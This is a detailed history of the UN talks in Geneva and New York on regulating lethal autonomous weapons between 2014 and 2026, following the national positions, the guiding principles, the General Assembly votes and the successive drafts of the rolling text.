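# The UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva, 2014 to 2026

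## The forum, the first meetings and the 2019 guiding principles

Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) are weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention once a person has activated them. Since 2014, governments have discussed them in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 United Nations treaty that prohibits or restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. The talks have produced eleven agreed principles and a draft set of elements for a possible agreement, but no treaty.

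Warships have for decades carried a simple weapon of this kind, the close-in weapon system, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles in the last seconds before impact. The crew switches it on and sets what it may fire at. The radar then detects an approaching object, the computer checks its speed and course against those settings, and the gun fires if they match. Nobody approves each shot because there is no time. Few people are alarmed by this gun, since it is used mostly over open water and against missiles. The concern is about similar systems used on land, among civilians, with software that selects human beings as targets.

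Much of the debate's vocabulary appears in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2013), which the South African lawyer Christof Heyns wrote for the UN Human Rights Council as its investigator on unlawful killings. Heyns distinguished weapons by the human's role. A remotely piloted drone has a human "in the loop", who chooses each target. With a human "on the loop", the machine chooses and a supervisor can override it. Heyns doubted that such supervision is always meaningful, because a processor may reach its result in nanoseconds, from data the supervisor cannot inspect. In that case he counted the weapon as autonomous. He also separated autonomous machines from automatic ones, such as household appliances, which run in structured and predictable surroundings.

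The ship's gun is hard to classify. It selects and engages targets by itself, so it is autonomous, but its surroundings are so predictable that it could equally be called automatic. States have argued over the boundary between the two ever since. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS, covers systems able to "identify, select, and engage a target" unaided, but even that wording has only provisional consent.

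### How the Convention works

The CCW is a framework treaty. The Convention itself contains general provisions, and the rules on particular weapons are in five protocols, each binding only on the states that accept it. The protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and unexploded munitions left after a war. Parties can add a protocol without renegotiating the rest of the treaty. Angela Kane, the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs when autonomous weapons first came up, has said this flexibility leaves room for a protocol on them.

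Parties decide by consensus, so a decision passes only if no party objects. The expert group must also conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus, according to the mandate printed in the GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018). The Convention had 117 parties in 2013 and now has 128, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. A rule adopted here would therefore have the consent of the armed forces best placed to build these weapons, which a treaty among like-minded states would lack. Any one of those governments can also block a rule it dislikes, which is why critics call consensus a veto.

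The forum has previously banned a weapon that no army had yet used widely. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland began to press for a rule against lasers designed to blind soldiers. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, held four expert meetings on these weapons between 1989 and 1991. In October 1995 the parties adopted a protocol that prohibits the use of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, and it came into force in 1998. The Chinese company Norinco built roughly 22 of a portable model, the ZM-87, and ended production in 2000 because of the ban.

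This precedent, which supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons often cite, fits those weapons imperfectly. A blinding laser is a single device with a recognisable purpose, while autonomy is a way of operating that engineers can build into a gun, a drone or a submarine. Heyns, a critic of autonomous weapons, conceded that they may be harder to restrict than others because they combine several technologies, many with other uses. The precedent is also old, and the last new protocol, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003.

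### How the issue arrived in 2013

Heyns published his report in April 2013. He recommended that every state adopt a national moratorium on the testing, production, transfer, deployment and use of these weapons until governments had agreed an international framework, and that the UN convene a high-level panel to propose one within a year. He doubted that machines could reliably apply international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, which obliges attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take precautions. But he allowed that they might manage it in some circumstances, and he reported the opposing view that robots could save lives on all sides. His deeper objection was that, even if machines could comply with the law, a human being ought to make the decision to kill and bear its moral burden. He also argued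 that timing mattered, because early promises of restraint tend not to last once a technology gives an advantage. Armed forces, for example, first used aeroplanes and drones only for surveillance and armed them later.

In the same month a group of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. By November it had 44 member organisations in 22 countries, and its coordinator, Wareham (2013), in *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots statement by Mary Wareham, HRW*, asked CCW parties for a pre-emptive ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons. States had by then debated Heyns's report at the Human Rights Council on 30 May, their first discussion of the subject in an international forum according to Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (2013). (Article 36 is a British organisation that scrutinises weapons. It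 takes its name from a treaty rule on reviewing them.)

Kane thought the subject belonged with disarmament and lobbied governments to move it there from the human rights bodies. In the General Assembly's disarmament committee, sixteen countries spoke in favour of taking it to the CCW. On 11 November France's ambassador, Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, who was chairing that year's consultations, proposed a mandate for a three-day informal meeting, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW adopts mandate to discuss killer robots* (2013) records. The parties adopted it four days later and extended the meeting to four days. They agreed to discuss "questions related to emerging technologies in the area of" lethal autonomous weapons systems. This wording, which is still used, committed nobody to the view that such weapons existed or needed new rules.

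The move to the CCW had drawbacks for those who shared Heyns's concerns. His proposed moratorium dropped out of the discussion, and human rights law largely did too. The CCW deals mainly with armed conflict, while human rights law also covers policing and other uses of force outside war.

### Three informal meetings and a formal group

Simon-Michel chaired the first meeting, on 13–16 May 2014. After a general debate, delegates discussed the technical questions on the CCW (2014) agenda: how autonomy differs from automaticity, and how predictable robots are. Germany's ambassador, Michael Biontino, chaired the meetings of April 2015 and April 2016. Over the three years, the experts also discussed law, ethics and military uses. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) counted 87 states at the first meeting, 90 at the second and 94 at the third.

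These meetings educated diplomats but produced no binding commitments. The 2016 meeting did have the power to agree recommendations by consensus. That December, the parties replaced the informal meetings with the GGE at the Fifth Review Conference, one of the periodic meetings at which they review the treaty and decide on new work. The GGE is open to every party, and other states, international organisations and campaigners can also take part. Its reports need the consent of every party, so an agreed sentence carries more weight than a chair's summary and is much harder to obtain.

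After three years of discussion, states still did not agree on what the problem was or how to address it. *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, an account by Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, explains that states therefore kept the group's mandate deliberately broad, asking it to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options". The GGE first met on 13–17 November 2017, chaired by Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India, and agreed that IHL applies fully to all weapons and that states remain responsible for those they deploy.

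The group made no progress on definitions. The United States proposed in *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017) that the group identify characteristics instead of negotiating a definition. In 2018 delegations offered many descriptions. One covered any system that can select and attack targets without human intervention, which includes the ship's gun. Another covered only a system that understands "higher level intent and direction" and chooses its own course of action. Armies then had few, if any, such systems. Some delegations said the talks did not concern existing weapons, while others said the weapons under discussion already existed.

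Gill got round the quarrel by presenting a diagram, known as the "sunrise slide", of the points at which people affect what a weapon does: political direction before development; research; testing and certification; deployment and command; use and abort; and assessment afterwards. Delegations that could not agree on what an autonomous weapon is could still agree that humans matter at each of these points. The drawback is that a state can claim that human involvement in design or testing makes up for its absence when the weapon fires. Some delegations answered that spreading control across the stages does not dilute responsibility, because accountability applies at every one.

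By the end of August 2018 the group had ten "possible guiding principles". In 2019, under Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia, it added one more and removed the word "possible". The parties endorsed all eleven that November.

### The eleven principles

At the start of the official text, states affirmed the principles "without prejudice to the result of future discussions" and described them as guidance for the group's continued work. The principles are not law. They fall into four groups by subject, which do not follow the lettering of the original.

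Principles (a), (e) and (h) concern existing law, and the first two restate it. Under (a), IHL "continues to apply fully to all weapons systems". Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019) points out that no state had argued otherwise. Under (e), states developing or acquiring a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This duty comes from Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions, and since the principle begins "in accordance with States' obligations", it places no new duty on a state outside that protocol. Under (h), states should consider using the new technologies "in upholding compliance with IHL", which is the American argument that more precise weapons can spare civilians. Article 36 replied that commanders can always comply with the law by not attacking, so compliance does not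 depend on better technology.

Principles (b), (c) and (d) deal with people. Humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines" (b), and states must ensure accountability, including through "a responsible chain of human command and control" (d). Most of this follows from existing law, which places its duties on states and persons, but it was still of some use that every military power in the talks accepted that a machine cannot be held accountable. Neither (b) nor (d) helps with the harder case that Article 36 raised, in which a commander is formally accountable for a system that superiors have authorised to operate so widely that its results are not reasonably the commander's doing.

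States added principle (c) in 2019, and it goes furthest on the human role. Human–machine interaction "should ensure" that the use of these weapons complies with international law, and its "quality and extent" depend on factors such as the operational context and the weapon's capabilities. This ties the human role to the lawfulness of the attack and allows stricter arrangements in a city than at sea. The ICRC (2019) welcomed the principle, but it sets no minimum level of human involvement. Because the interaction may take place "at various stages of the life cycle", a government can still argue that careful programming long before the attack is enough.

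Under principle (f), states that develop or acquire such weapons should consider physical security and the risks of hacking, proliferation and acquisition by terrorists. Under (g), they should make risk assessment part of the design, testing and deployment of "any weapons systems". These policy commitments go somewhat beyond the legal review in (e). The NGO Article 36 dismissed (f) as applicable to any weapon. It saw more promise in (g), whose loose wording might cover cumulative harms that are left out when a single attack is assessed under IHL.

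The last three principles concern the debate more than the weapons. Policymakers should not describe the technology as if it were human (i). Nothing done in the CCW should hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology (j). Article 36 found this fear implausible because the ban on blinding lasers had no evident effect on civilian products. The CCW is "an appropriate framework" for the subject (k), though the text does not call it the only one.

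The list's omissions matter at least as much as its contents. It doesn't define the weapons, so states never settled which ones the principles cover. It adds no prohibitions to those already in IHL and requires no particular degree of human control. The principles use "must" where states repeat duties that they mostly accept already, and "should" where they go further. The same wording applies to the ship's gun and to a drone that searches a town for people matching a sensor profile. Any difference in how states ought to treat the two is left to the "range of factors" in (c).

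The omission of human control was deliberate. In 2018 the chair had recorded that delegations generally viewed it as a core concept. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin recount that the following year the American delegation insisted on removing "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from the GGE's report, despite criticism from Brazil and Costa Rica. The United States prefers "human judgement", in line with a Defense Department directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The two terms can lead to different weapons, because a commander can exercise judgement before launch and then have no further say, whereas control, on a strict reading, implies being able to intervene afterwards. According to the chair's summary in the GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2019 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2019), some delegations objected to the strict reading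 because many weapons already in service cannot be supervised in real time.

### The camps by 2019

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots counted 26 states in favour of a ban in April 2018, among them Algeria, Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Chile, Egypt, Mexico and Pakistan. China was the only permanent member of the Security Council on the list. That August, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed that the CCW negotiate a legally binding instrument to ensure human control over the "critical functions" of selecting and engaging targets. They gave both ethical and legal reasons. Brazil warned that autonomous weapons would weaken the idea of accountability, which it understood as people being legally answerable for their own choices.

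France and Germany wanted a political declaration, a public commitment without legal force, that would affirm the need for human control and might lead to a code of conduct. In 2019 they had the eleven principles attached to a declaration by the Alliance for Multilateralism, a diplomatic grouping they led. In Article 36's view, this let them say they had delivered the declaration they had promised, although the wording of the principles had not changed.

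Australia, Israel, Russia and the United States argued that existing law was enough, because IHL already forbids indiscriminate attacks and obliges states to review new weapons. The United States and Russia also argued that autonomy could improve respect for the law through greater precision. The dispute was largely about how far weapons reviews could be relied on. Austria objected that each state conducts them at its own discretion, so they create no common standard. The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, a group of scientists, added that functions built on machine learning are difficult to review at all. The defenders of existing law could not give an answer that outsiders could check, because states do not have to publish the conclusions of their reviews.

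Russia differed somewhat even from its allies on this question. It wanted the group to consider only future systems with advanced artificial intelligence. At a late-night session in August 2019, its delegates frustrated other delegations by repeatedly denying that autonomy was a key characteristic of LAWS.

China's position needs separate treatment, because it supported a ban in words that would have banned very little. In December 2016 it endorsed a binding protocol on the model of the one on blinding lasers. On 13 April 2018 it announced that it wished to negotiate a protocol against fully autonomous lethal weapons, and stressed that this meant their use only, which left development and production free. Its position paper that month gave such weapons five characteristics, which Kania (2018), in *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, sets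 out:

- lethality;
- no human intervention or control during the entire process of executing a task;
- no way to terminate the weapon once it has started;
- indiscriminate effect, in that it kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets";
- evolution, meaning that it learns from its environment and expands its capabilities beyond human expectations.

This definition excludes any weapon that has an off switch or can distinguish a tank from a bus. Kania observed that such a ban could implicitly legitimise everything else, including highly autonomous systems with a failsafe. The fourth characteristic narrows the ban's effect further, since IHL already forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. On the day of China's announcement, its air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. Kania suspected that China wanted to put pressure on militaries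 whose publics are more sensitive to the issue, but she also thought the Chinese army unlikely to deploy machines it could not control, because its command culture strongly favours central authority. Counting China among the 26 made support for a ban look broader than it was.

The parties could not reconcile these positions in November 2019, so they extended the talks. They asked the GGE for recommendations on the "clarification, consideration and development" of a "normative and operational framework", in time for the 2021 Review Conference. Russia objected to the word "development", but the parties kept it. Russia had more success in limiting the number of meeting days. Almost every other state wanted 30 days over the two years, but Russia cited the Convention's poor finances and insisted on 20. The parties settled on 10 days in 2020 and between 10 and 20 in 2021.

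## The failed 2021 Review Conference and the turn to the General Assembly

In 2019 the parties had asked the GGE for recommendations in time for the Sixth Review Conference, which met in Geneva on 13–17 December 2021. The next review conference was five years away, so supporters of a treaty wanted this one to open negotiations on a protocol. Human Rights Watch (2021), a co-founder of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, described the choice as negotiating a protocol within the CCW or starting negotiations outside it. The pandemic had disrupted the GGE's work for more than a year, but the group met for 20 days between August and December 2021, more than in any earlier year.

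### The proposals of 2021

The ICRC had urged states since 2015 to agree limits on autonomous weapons. On 12 May 2021 it recommended that they do so through new binding law. Its concern began with how the weapons work. A person activates the weapon, which then compares what its sensors detect with a "target profile", a generalised description of a target, and strikes when the two match. The user therefore does not choose, or even know, exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where. The ICRC proposed three rules:

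1. Prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.
2. Prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to apply force against persons.
3. Restrict all the others. States could limit the types of target (for example, to objects that are military by nature), the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations (for example, to places without civilians). They should also require effective human supervision, with the ability to intervene and switch the weapon off.

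The first rule stays close to existing law, which already forbids indiscriminate weapons. The second goes further, because IHL allows armies to attack enemy soldiers. The ICRC justified this second rule partly on ethical grounds and partly by the need to protect civilians and soldiers who are wounded or have surrendered. Under these rules a navy could keep its close-in gun, but nobody could use a drone that searches a town for people to attack. The ICRC (2026) was still asking for the same prohibitions and limits five years later.

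States disagreed about these limits. Bruun reports in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems* that Argentina, Palestine and the Philippines supported restricting the weapons to military objects and excluding human targets, while France, the Netherlands and Switzerland doubted that this was legally feasible. France and Germany preferred to ban fully autonomous systems and regulate partially autonomous ones. Several delegations replied that nobody could reliably distinguish between the two.

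Both schemes were versions of the two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and restricts the rest. This approach gained support during 2021. Bruun saw agreement emerging that the rules should depend on how a force uses a weapon, and that the prohibitions should cover weapons that cannot be used in compliance with IHL. That was the easiest prohibition to accept, since using such a weapon is already illegal. Proposals to ban weapons that are "inherently unpredictable", or that lack "meaningful human control", remained in dispute.

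The United States wanted no new law. At the GGE's December session, its delegate Josh Dorosin proposed a "non-binding code of conduct" (Space War, *US proposes code of conduct at UN for killer robots*), which the parties would have spent two years working on. Portugal suggested a compendium of the existing IHL rules that apply to autonomous weapons, but Palestine and the Philippines feared it would imply that those rules were enough. Russia thought they were and opposed any new norms, though it could accept a manual or compendium without legal force. Human Rights Watch (2021) counted 40 states that had called for new law to ban and restrict these weapons, including China, which still wanted to ban only their use.

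These positions on the form of an agreement came partly from a dispute about what the law already requires. Austria, Brazil and the ICRC argued that IHL requires value judgements that people cannot hand to a machine. France, Japan, Russia and the United States replied that IHL does not explicitly require human involvement. Under the first view, a treaty would mostly spell out a duty that armies already have, but under the second it would impose a new one, which governments developing these weapons had reason to resist.

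### December 2021

The GGE's chair, Ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve of Belgium, tried to give each side something. He proposed that the Review Conference issue a political declaration recording what the group had agreed, and that it give the group a new mandate. According to Stop Killer Robots' *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* (2021), his draft report endorsed a two-tier structure and would have had the group "negotiate an instrument" in 2022. (Stop Killer Robots is the campaign's shorter name.)

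The group discussed this draft from 2 to 8 December. India, Turkey and the United States said that the declaration went too far and should keep to language the group had already agreed, such as the guiding principles. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland and Mexico thought that a declaration confined to those principles would ignore two years of work. The United States and others also objected that the word "instrument" in the mandate suggested a treaty, while Russia wanted only to renew the 2019 mandate. Pecsteen appealed for "constructive ambiguity", without success. On the last day the group deleted the substantive sections from its report, and they appeared only in a chair's summary, which does not commit any state. In one of the few remaining paragraphs, the group said that it had considered various conclusions and recommendations "but no consensus was reached", and it did not recommend a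 mandate.

That left the decision to the Review Conference the following week. After informal consultations, delegations agreed on a compromise, which the conference adopted on 17 December. The official text, reprinted in the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022), instructs the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", which could mean anything from a treaty to a manual. Supporters of a treaty got one phrase they could use, an instruction to take into account "the example of existing protocols within the Convention". The mandate gave the group 10 days of meetings in 2022, although most delegations had wanted 15 or 20.

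*The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots* (Kahn, 2021) reports that an American delegate called this "a dream mandate" because it ruled out no outcome. Most of the delegations that spoke in the public debate on 16 December accepted it with regret. Austria doubted that something was better than nothing on such an urgent subject, and Palestine argued that postponement was not neutral because it gave weapons developers time to work before any rules existed. The United States replied that disappointment was not failure, and that multilateral diplomacy means continuing to work until everyone agrees. Acheson (2021), who recorded the exchange for a women's peace organisation in *CCW Report, Vol. 9, No. 12*, thought this defence disingenuous because the US government kept withholding its own agreement. In a joint protest, sixteen states, including Austria, Brazil, Germany,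 Italy and the Netherlands, wrote that states should block consensus "responsibly and seldom, and only when all other avenues are exhausted".

Campaigners blamed different states. Stop Killer Robots blamed a small group including the United States, Britain, India and Russia for the failure in the GGE. Human Rights Watch held Russia, the United States, India and Israel primarily responsible for the outcome of the conference. According to Bruun, many delegations saw Russia as a significant obstacle. It is probably impossible to list every state responsible, because under consensus one objection is enough to block a decision, and a government that shares it can stay silent. But Russia was clearly not alone. The United States had been more flexible, offering a code of conduct, but it opposed a negotiating mandate just as firmly.

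### Two more years in Geneva

The GGE first met under its new mandate on 7 March 2022, less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. Ambassador Flávio Soares Damico of Brazil chaired the meeting. Russia refused to adopt the agenda, saying that sanctions had prevented its representatives from travelling to Geneva. The group spent two of its five days on this dispute and the other three in closed, informal meetings with no procedural standing. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) treats the episode as evidence that consensus lets one state stop all formal work.

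The July session began better. Damico circulated a draft report containing both prohibitions and regulations, and according to Stop Killer Robots, virtually every delegation worked on it constructively for four days. The draft fell apart on the last day. Russia asked for the report to specify that the group had discussed substance only on 25 and 26 July, although it had also done so in March and later in July. The adopted report gives the dates Russia asked for. Russia and India tried to stop non-governmental organisations from commenting on the draft, but the chair let the organisations speak after many states, including the United States, defended them.

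The remaining conclusions fill less than a page. They list the options that delegations had raised, from a binding instrument to the view that "no further legal measures are needed", without choosing among them. They also affirm that a state is responsible for any internationally wrongful act involving these weapons, as international law already provided. The group recommended much the same mandate for 2023, promising to "intensify" its consideration of proposals.

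The proposals had gone further than the report. A group of states including Argentina, the Philippines and Sierra Leone submitted a complete draft protocol. European governments, including France, Germany and Italy, submitted a paper that would prohibit weapons entirely outside human control and regulate the others. This two-tier approach thus had support both from states that demanded a treaty and from states that had earlier preferred a declaration. Its support was this broad partly because it left open the hard questions of which weapons belong in the first tier and whether the result should be binding. Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States instead proposed a list of principles and good practices, and in March 2023 the State Department told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not the right time" to negotiate a binding instrument.

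The GGE met in March and May 2023, and this time it reached substantive conclusions. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the group concluded in its report that states must not deploy a weapon that cannot comply with international law, and that they should limit the targets, duration and scope of the weapons' operations. Those limits resemble the ICRC's third rule, but the report contained nothing like the second rule, on human targets.

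In November 2023 the parties gave the group a new mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The United States and others had resisted the word "instrument" two years earlier, but it was now acceptable because the added phrase made clear that it need not mean a treaty. The task was more definite than in 2021, when the group only had to consider measures, though it still could not negotiate a text. The group's next chair, Robert in den Bosch, told diplomats in 2025 that this was its first three-year mandate (*IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). The group began drafting in 2024. It was to finish preferably before the end of 2025 and report to the Seventh Review Conference at the end of 2026.

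### A second track in New York

By then states had also taken the subject to the UN General Assembly, where every UN member has a vote and a majority decides. They began with a joint statement in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and votes on draft resolutions before they go to the full Assembly. The statement followed more than eight years of inconclusive talks in Geneva, according to the Arms Control Association.

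In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called on states to conclude a treaty by the end of 2026. Their *Joint call by the UN Secretary General* argued that it was "not too late to take action" and that a decade of discussion had laid the foundation for explicit prohibitions and restrictions. The political target had no legal force, and the call went further than the mandate the GGE was about to receive. In den Bosch later acknowledged that a binding instrument was beyond his mandate. States missed the target. Deen's *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Guterres was still urging them to move towards negotiations. The Geneva work now runs to 2028, according to AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

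The Assembly took up its first resolution on the weapons in the same autumn as the joint call, and has taken up another every year since. Austria sponsored the first three with a group of other states.

| Year | Resolution | Stage of the vote | For, against, abstaining | Who voted against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 78/241 | Plenary, 22 December | 152, 4, 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| 2024 | 79/62 | Plenary, 2 December | 166, 3, 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
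| 2025 | 80/57 | Plenary, 1 December | 164, 6, 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | Draft L.37 | First Committee, 29 October | 163, 5, 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The last figure is not directly comparable with the others because attendance differs between the committee and the plenary. In 2025, the committee approved the draft with 156 votes in favour (Stop Killer Robots, 2025), and the plenary adopted it a few weeks later with 164. Committee support rose by seven votes between 2025 and 2026.

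Support held at around 160 states while the wording of the resolutions became more demanding. In 2023 the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and 73 states sent them. In 2024 it arranged two days of consultations. In 2025 it called on CCW parties to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", but it scheduled no further meeting. The 2026 draft resolution calls on them to "advance to negotiations on an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems" (quoted in Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

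The United States voted for the 2024 resolution but against the next two. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, attribute the American and Israeli shift in 2025 to several likely causes, including the change of administration in Washington, rising international tension and objections to the text. The American explanation of its vote that autumn on another resolution, about military AI in general, suggests a broader objection. The delegation said that resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology", according to Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

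Resolutions of this kind are non-binding recommendations, and they cannot change the GGE's mandate. Only the CCW parties can do that, by consensus. The Assembly can commission reports, convene meetings and show how few governments oppose a proposal. It can also start treaty negotiations itself, as it did for the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, but none of these four texts does so. A government that votes in favour does not necessarily want a treaty. The 2026 draft calls for "an instrument", which a government that wants only a political declaration can support. China, which the campaigners count among the supporters of new law, abstained in 2025.

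The consultations under the 2024 resolution took place in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025, with 96 states present. They were the first UN-mandated meeting on autonomous weapons held at UN headquarters. Experts briefed delegates on law, security, technology and ethics, and took questions. Many states welcomed the chance to discuss the danger of armed groups acquiring these weapons, as well as police use and human rights, which the Geneva talks had largely left aside.

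Some delegations thought New York was a better place to address the issue, because every state has a mission there, while many have none in Geneva, and because no single state can block a decision in the General Assembly. In den Bosch preferred a slower agreement "with everybody on board" to a quick one with little support among the main military powers. Most states agreed for the time being that the Assembly should complement the CCW, not replace it. Bruun and colleagues observed that the GGE's three-year mandate had made states cautious elsewhere, because they were waiting to see what the group would produce in 2026.

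The First Committee voted on 29 October 2026, less than three weeks before the Seventh Review Conference. Five states voted against, and all but North Korea are parties to the CCW, so in Geneva any one of the other four could block the negotiations that 163 states had just requested.

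## The rolling text and the Seventh Review Conference, 2024 to 2026

By the time of that vote, the GGE had finished the "set of elements" required by its 2023 mandate. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had developed them over 30 days of formal meetings, ten a year from 2024 to 2026, and in many informal consultations. He described his method to the Review Conference's preparatory committee in September 2026, in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. (The UN makes its transcripts with speech-recognition software. They are not official records, and quoted words may be slightly wrong.) States submitted proposals at the first session of 2024. He merged these with the group's earlier conclusions into a single draft, presented it at the second session, and kept revising it as delegations commented, so diplomats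 called it the rolling text.

Complete versions of the rolling text appeared in November 2024, May 2025, December 2025 and June 2026. During sessions the chair sometimes reissued one part from day to day, as the list in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) shows. The group worked on the understanding that there was no consensus on any part until there was consensus on the whole, so any delegation could reopen a settled paragraph in the final week.

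Support for negotiating on this basis grew quickly. On the last day of the September 2025 session, 42 states said they were ready to do so, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on Autonomous Weapons Digs into Details of Elements* (2025). By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 such states, including 66 parties to the CCW, just over half of the Convention's members. These states thought the draft good enough to start from, though they had not endorsed every paragraph.

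### The version of December 2025

The rolling text of 18 December 2025 has five parts. The first describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that can find, choose and attack a target unaided. A system still fits this description if a person has set the parameters of its targets, or if its user intends only to damage objects, so a ship's close-in gun fits. A last clause lets states exclude certain types of system later, which would give navies a way to exempt the gun.

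Part II restates existing law. IHL applies fully to the development and use of LAWS, and its obligations fall on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". In cases that no treaty covers, people remain protected by the principles of humanity and "the dictates of public conscience", a formula from the 1899 Hague peace conference.

Part III prohibits using LAWS that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering or that cannot otherwise comply with IHL, and directing any LAWS at civilians. A further prohibition covers weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit "as required by IHL in the circumstances of their use", so a weapon that is lawful at sea could be unlawful in a town. States also "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that cannot be used lawfully, apart from a minimum number for training and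 countermeasures.

The same part deals with the human role, and here the wording weakens. "Context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep the use of LAWS within the law. That is firmer than the 2019 principle on human–machine interaction, but the measures that would give it content come under the word "should". States should:

- have a human assess the legal obligations, with due regard for ethical considerations;
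- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
- ensure that the system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention;
- ensure that they can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it disables itself;
- keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

The last of these comes close to the ICRC's proposal to rule out human targets. But because it says "should", it would not stop a government that disagreed.

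Part IV covers the weapon's life cycle and lists only measures that states should take "in addition to their legal obligations". They should review the legality of new systems and of significant modifications to old ones, test them in realistic simulations, train commanders and operators, and reduce both bias in the data and automation bias, which is people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Part V, on accountability, again uses the word "must". States must ensure that individuals are accountable, suppress violations by persons under their jurisdiction, and have internal mechanisms to investigate incidents. They should also provide interfaces that operators can understand.

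As in the guiding principles, the draft uses firm verbs such as "must" and "shall" mostly for duties that states already had. This made the draft easier to accept, but it also gave cautious governments a reason to examine every "must" and "shall", since either word could later be used as evidence of what the law requires.

### The last week of the expert group

In July 2026, Robert in den Bosch turned the elements into the conclusions of a draft report. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) welcomed them as capturing much of the substance of the discussions.

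The final session opened on 31 August. That week, Reuters reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) that most countries supported the draft, but that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions. According to the report, a senior diplomat said that the American position had hardened over the previous six months and that Washington now favoured something closer to guidelines than a treaty. The United States had formally asked at least six countries for support, which one diplomat took as a sign that it was seriously trying to reach consensus.

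On the morning of Thursday 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft and explained it paragraph by paragraph, in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He had removed the paragraph on manufacture, stockpiling and transfer. Some delegations, he said, would not accept "shall" because it implied a treaty, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already had. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the loss, but the first reactions to the draft were warm. South Korea thought the group had reached its goal, and Canada and France could accept the draft as it stood. Switzerland called it a possible "landing zone" but warned that diluting it further could make the whole package fail. The United States thought the approach balanced and said the remaining work was technical, namely to state legal principles accurately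 and mark clearly whatever was not law. Russia wanted more "fine-tuning". The chair sent the most contentious paragraphs, including those on the human role, to an informal meeting that evening.

The group adopted its report the next day. The South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21, in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), compared the published version with the rolling text of 5 June and found that the following had gone:

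- the requirement that states be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain the system's operation sufficiently;
- the prohibition on use where the effects cannot be anticipated and limited;
- the paragraph on manufacture, acquisition, stockpiling and transfer;
- the bar on substantial changes to targets or mission parameters without human approval;
- the review of modifications to existing systems;
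- the limit on the number of engagements.

All of these except the first, the requirement of predictability and reliability, were also in the December version, so delegations that opposed that requirement were resisting a more recent addition. On 3 September, Armenia was still thanking the chair for keeping the safeguards on reliability, so they were removed in roughly the last day and a half of the week.

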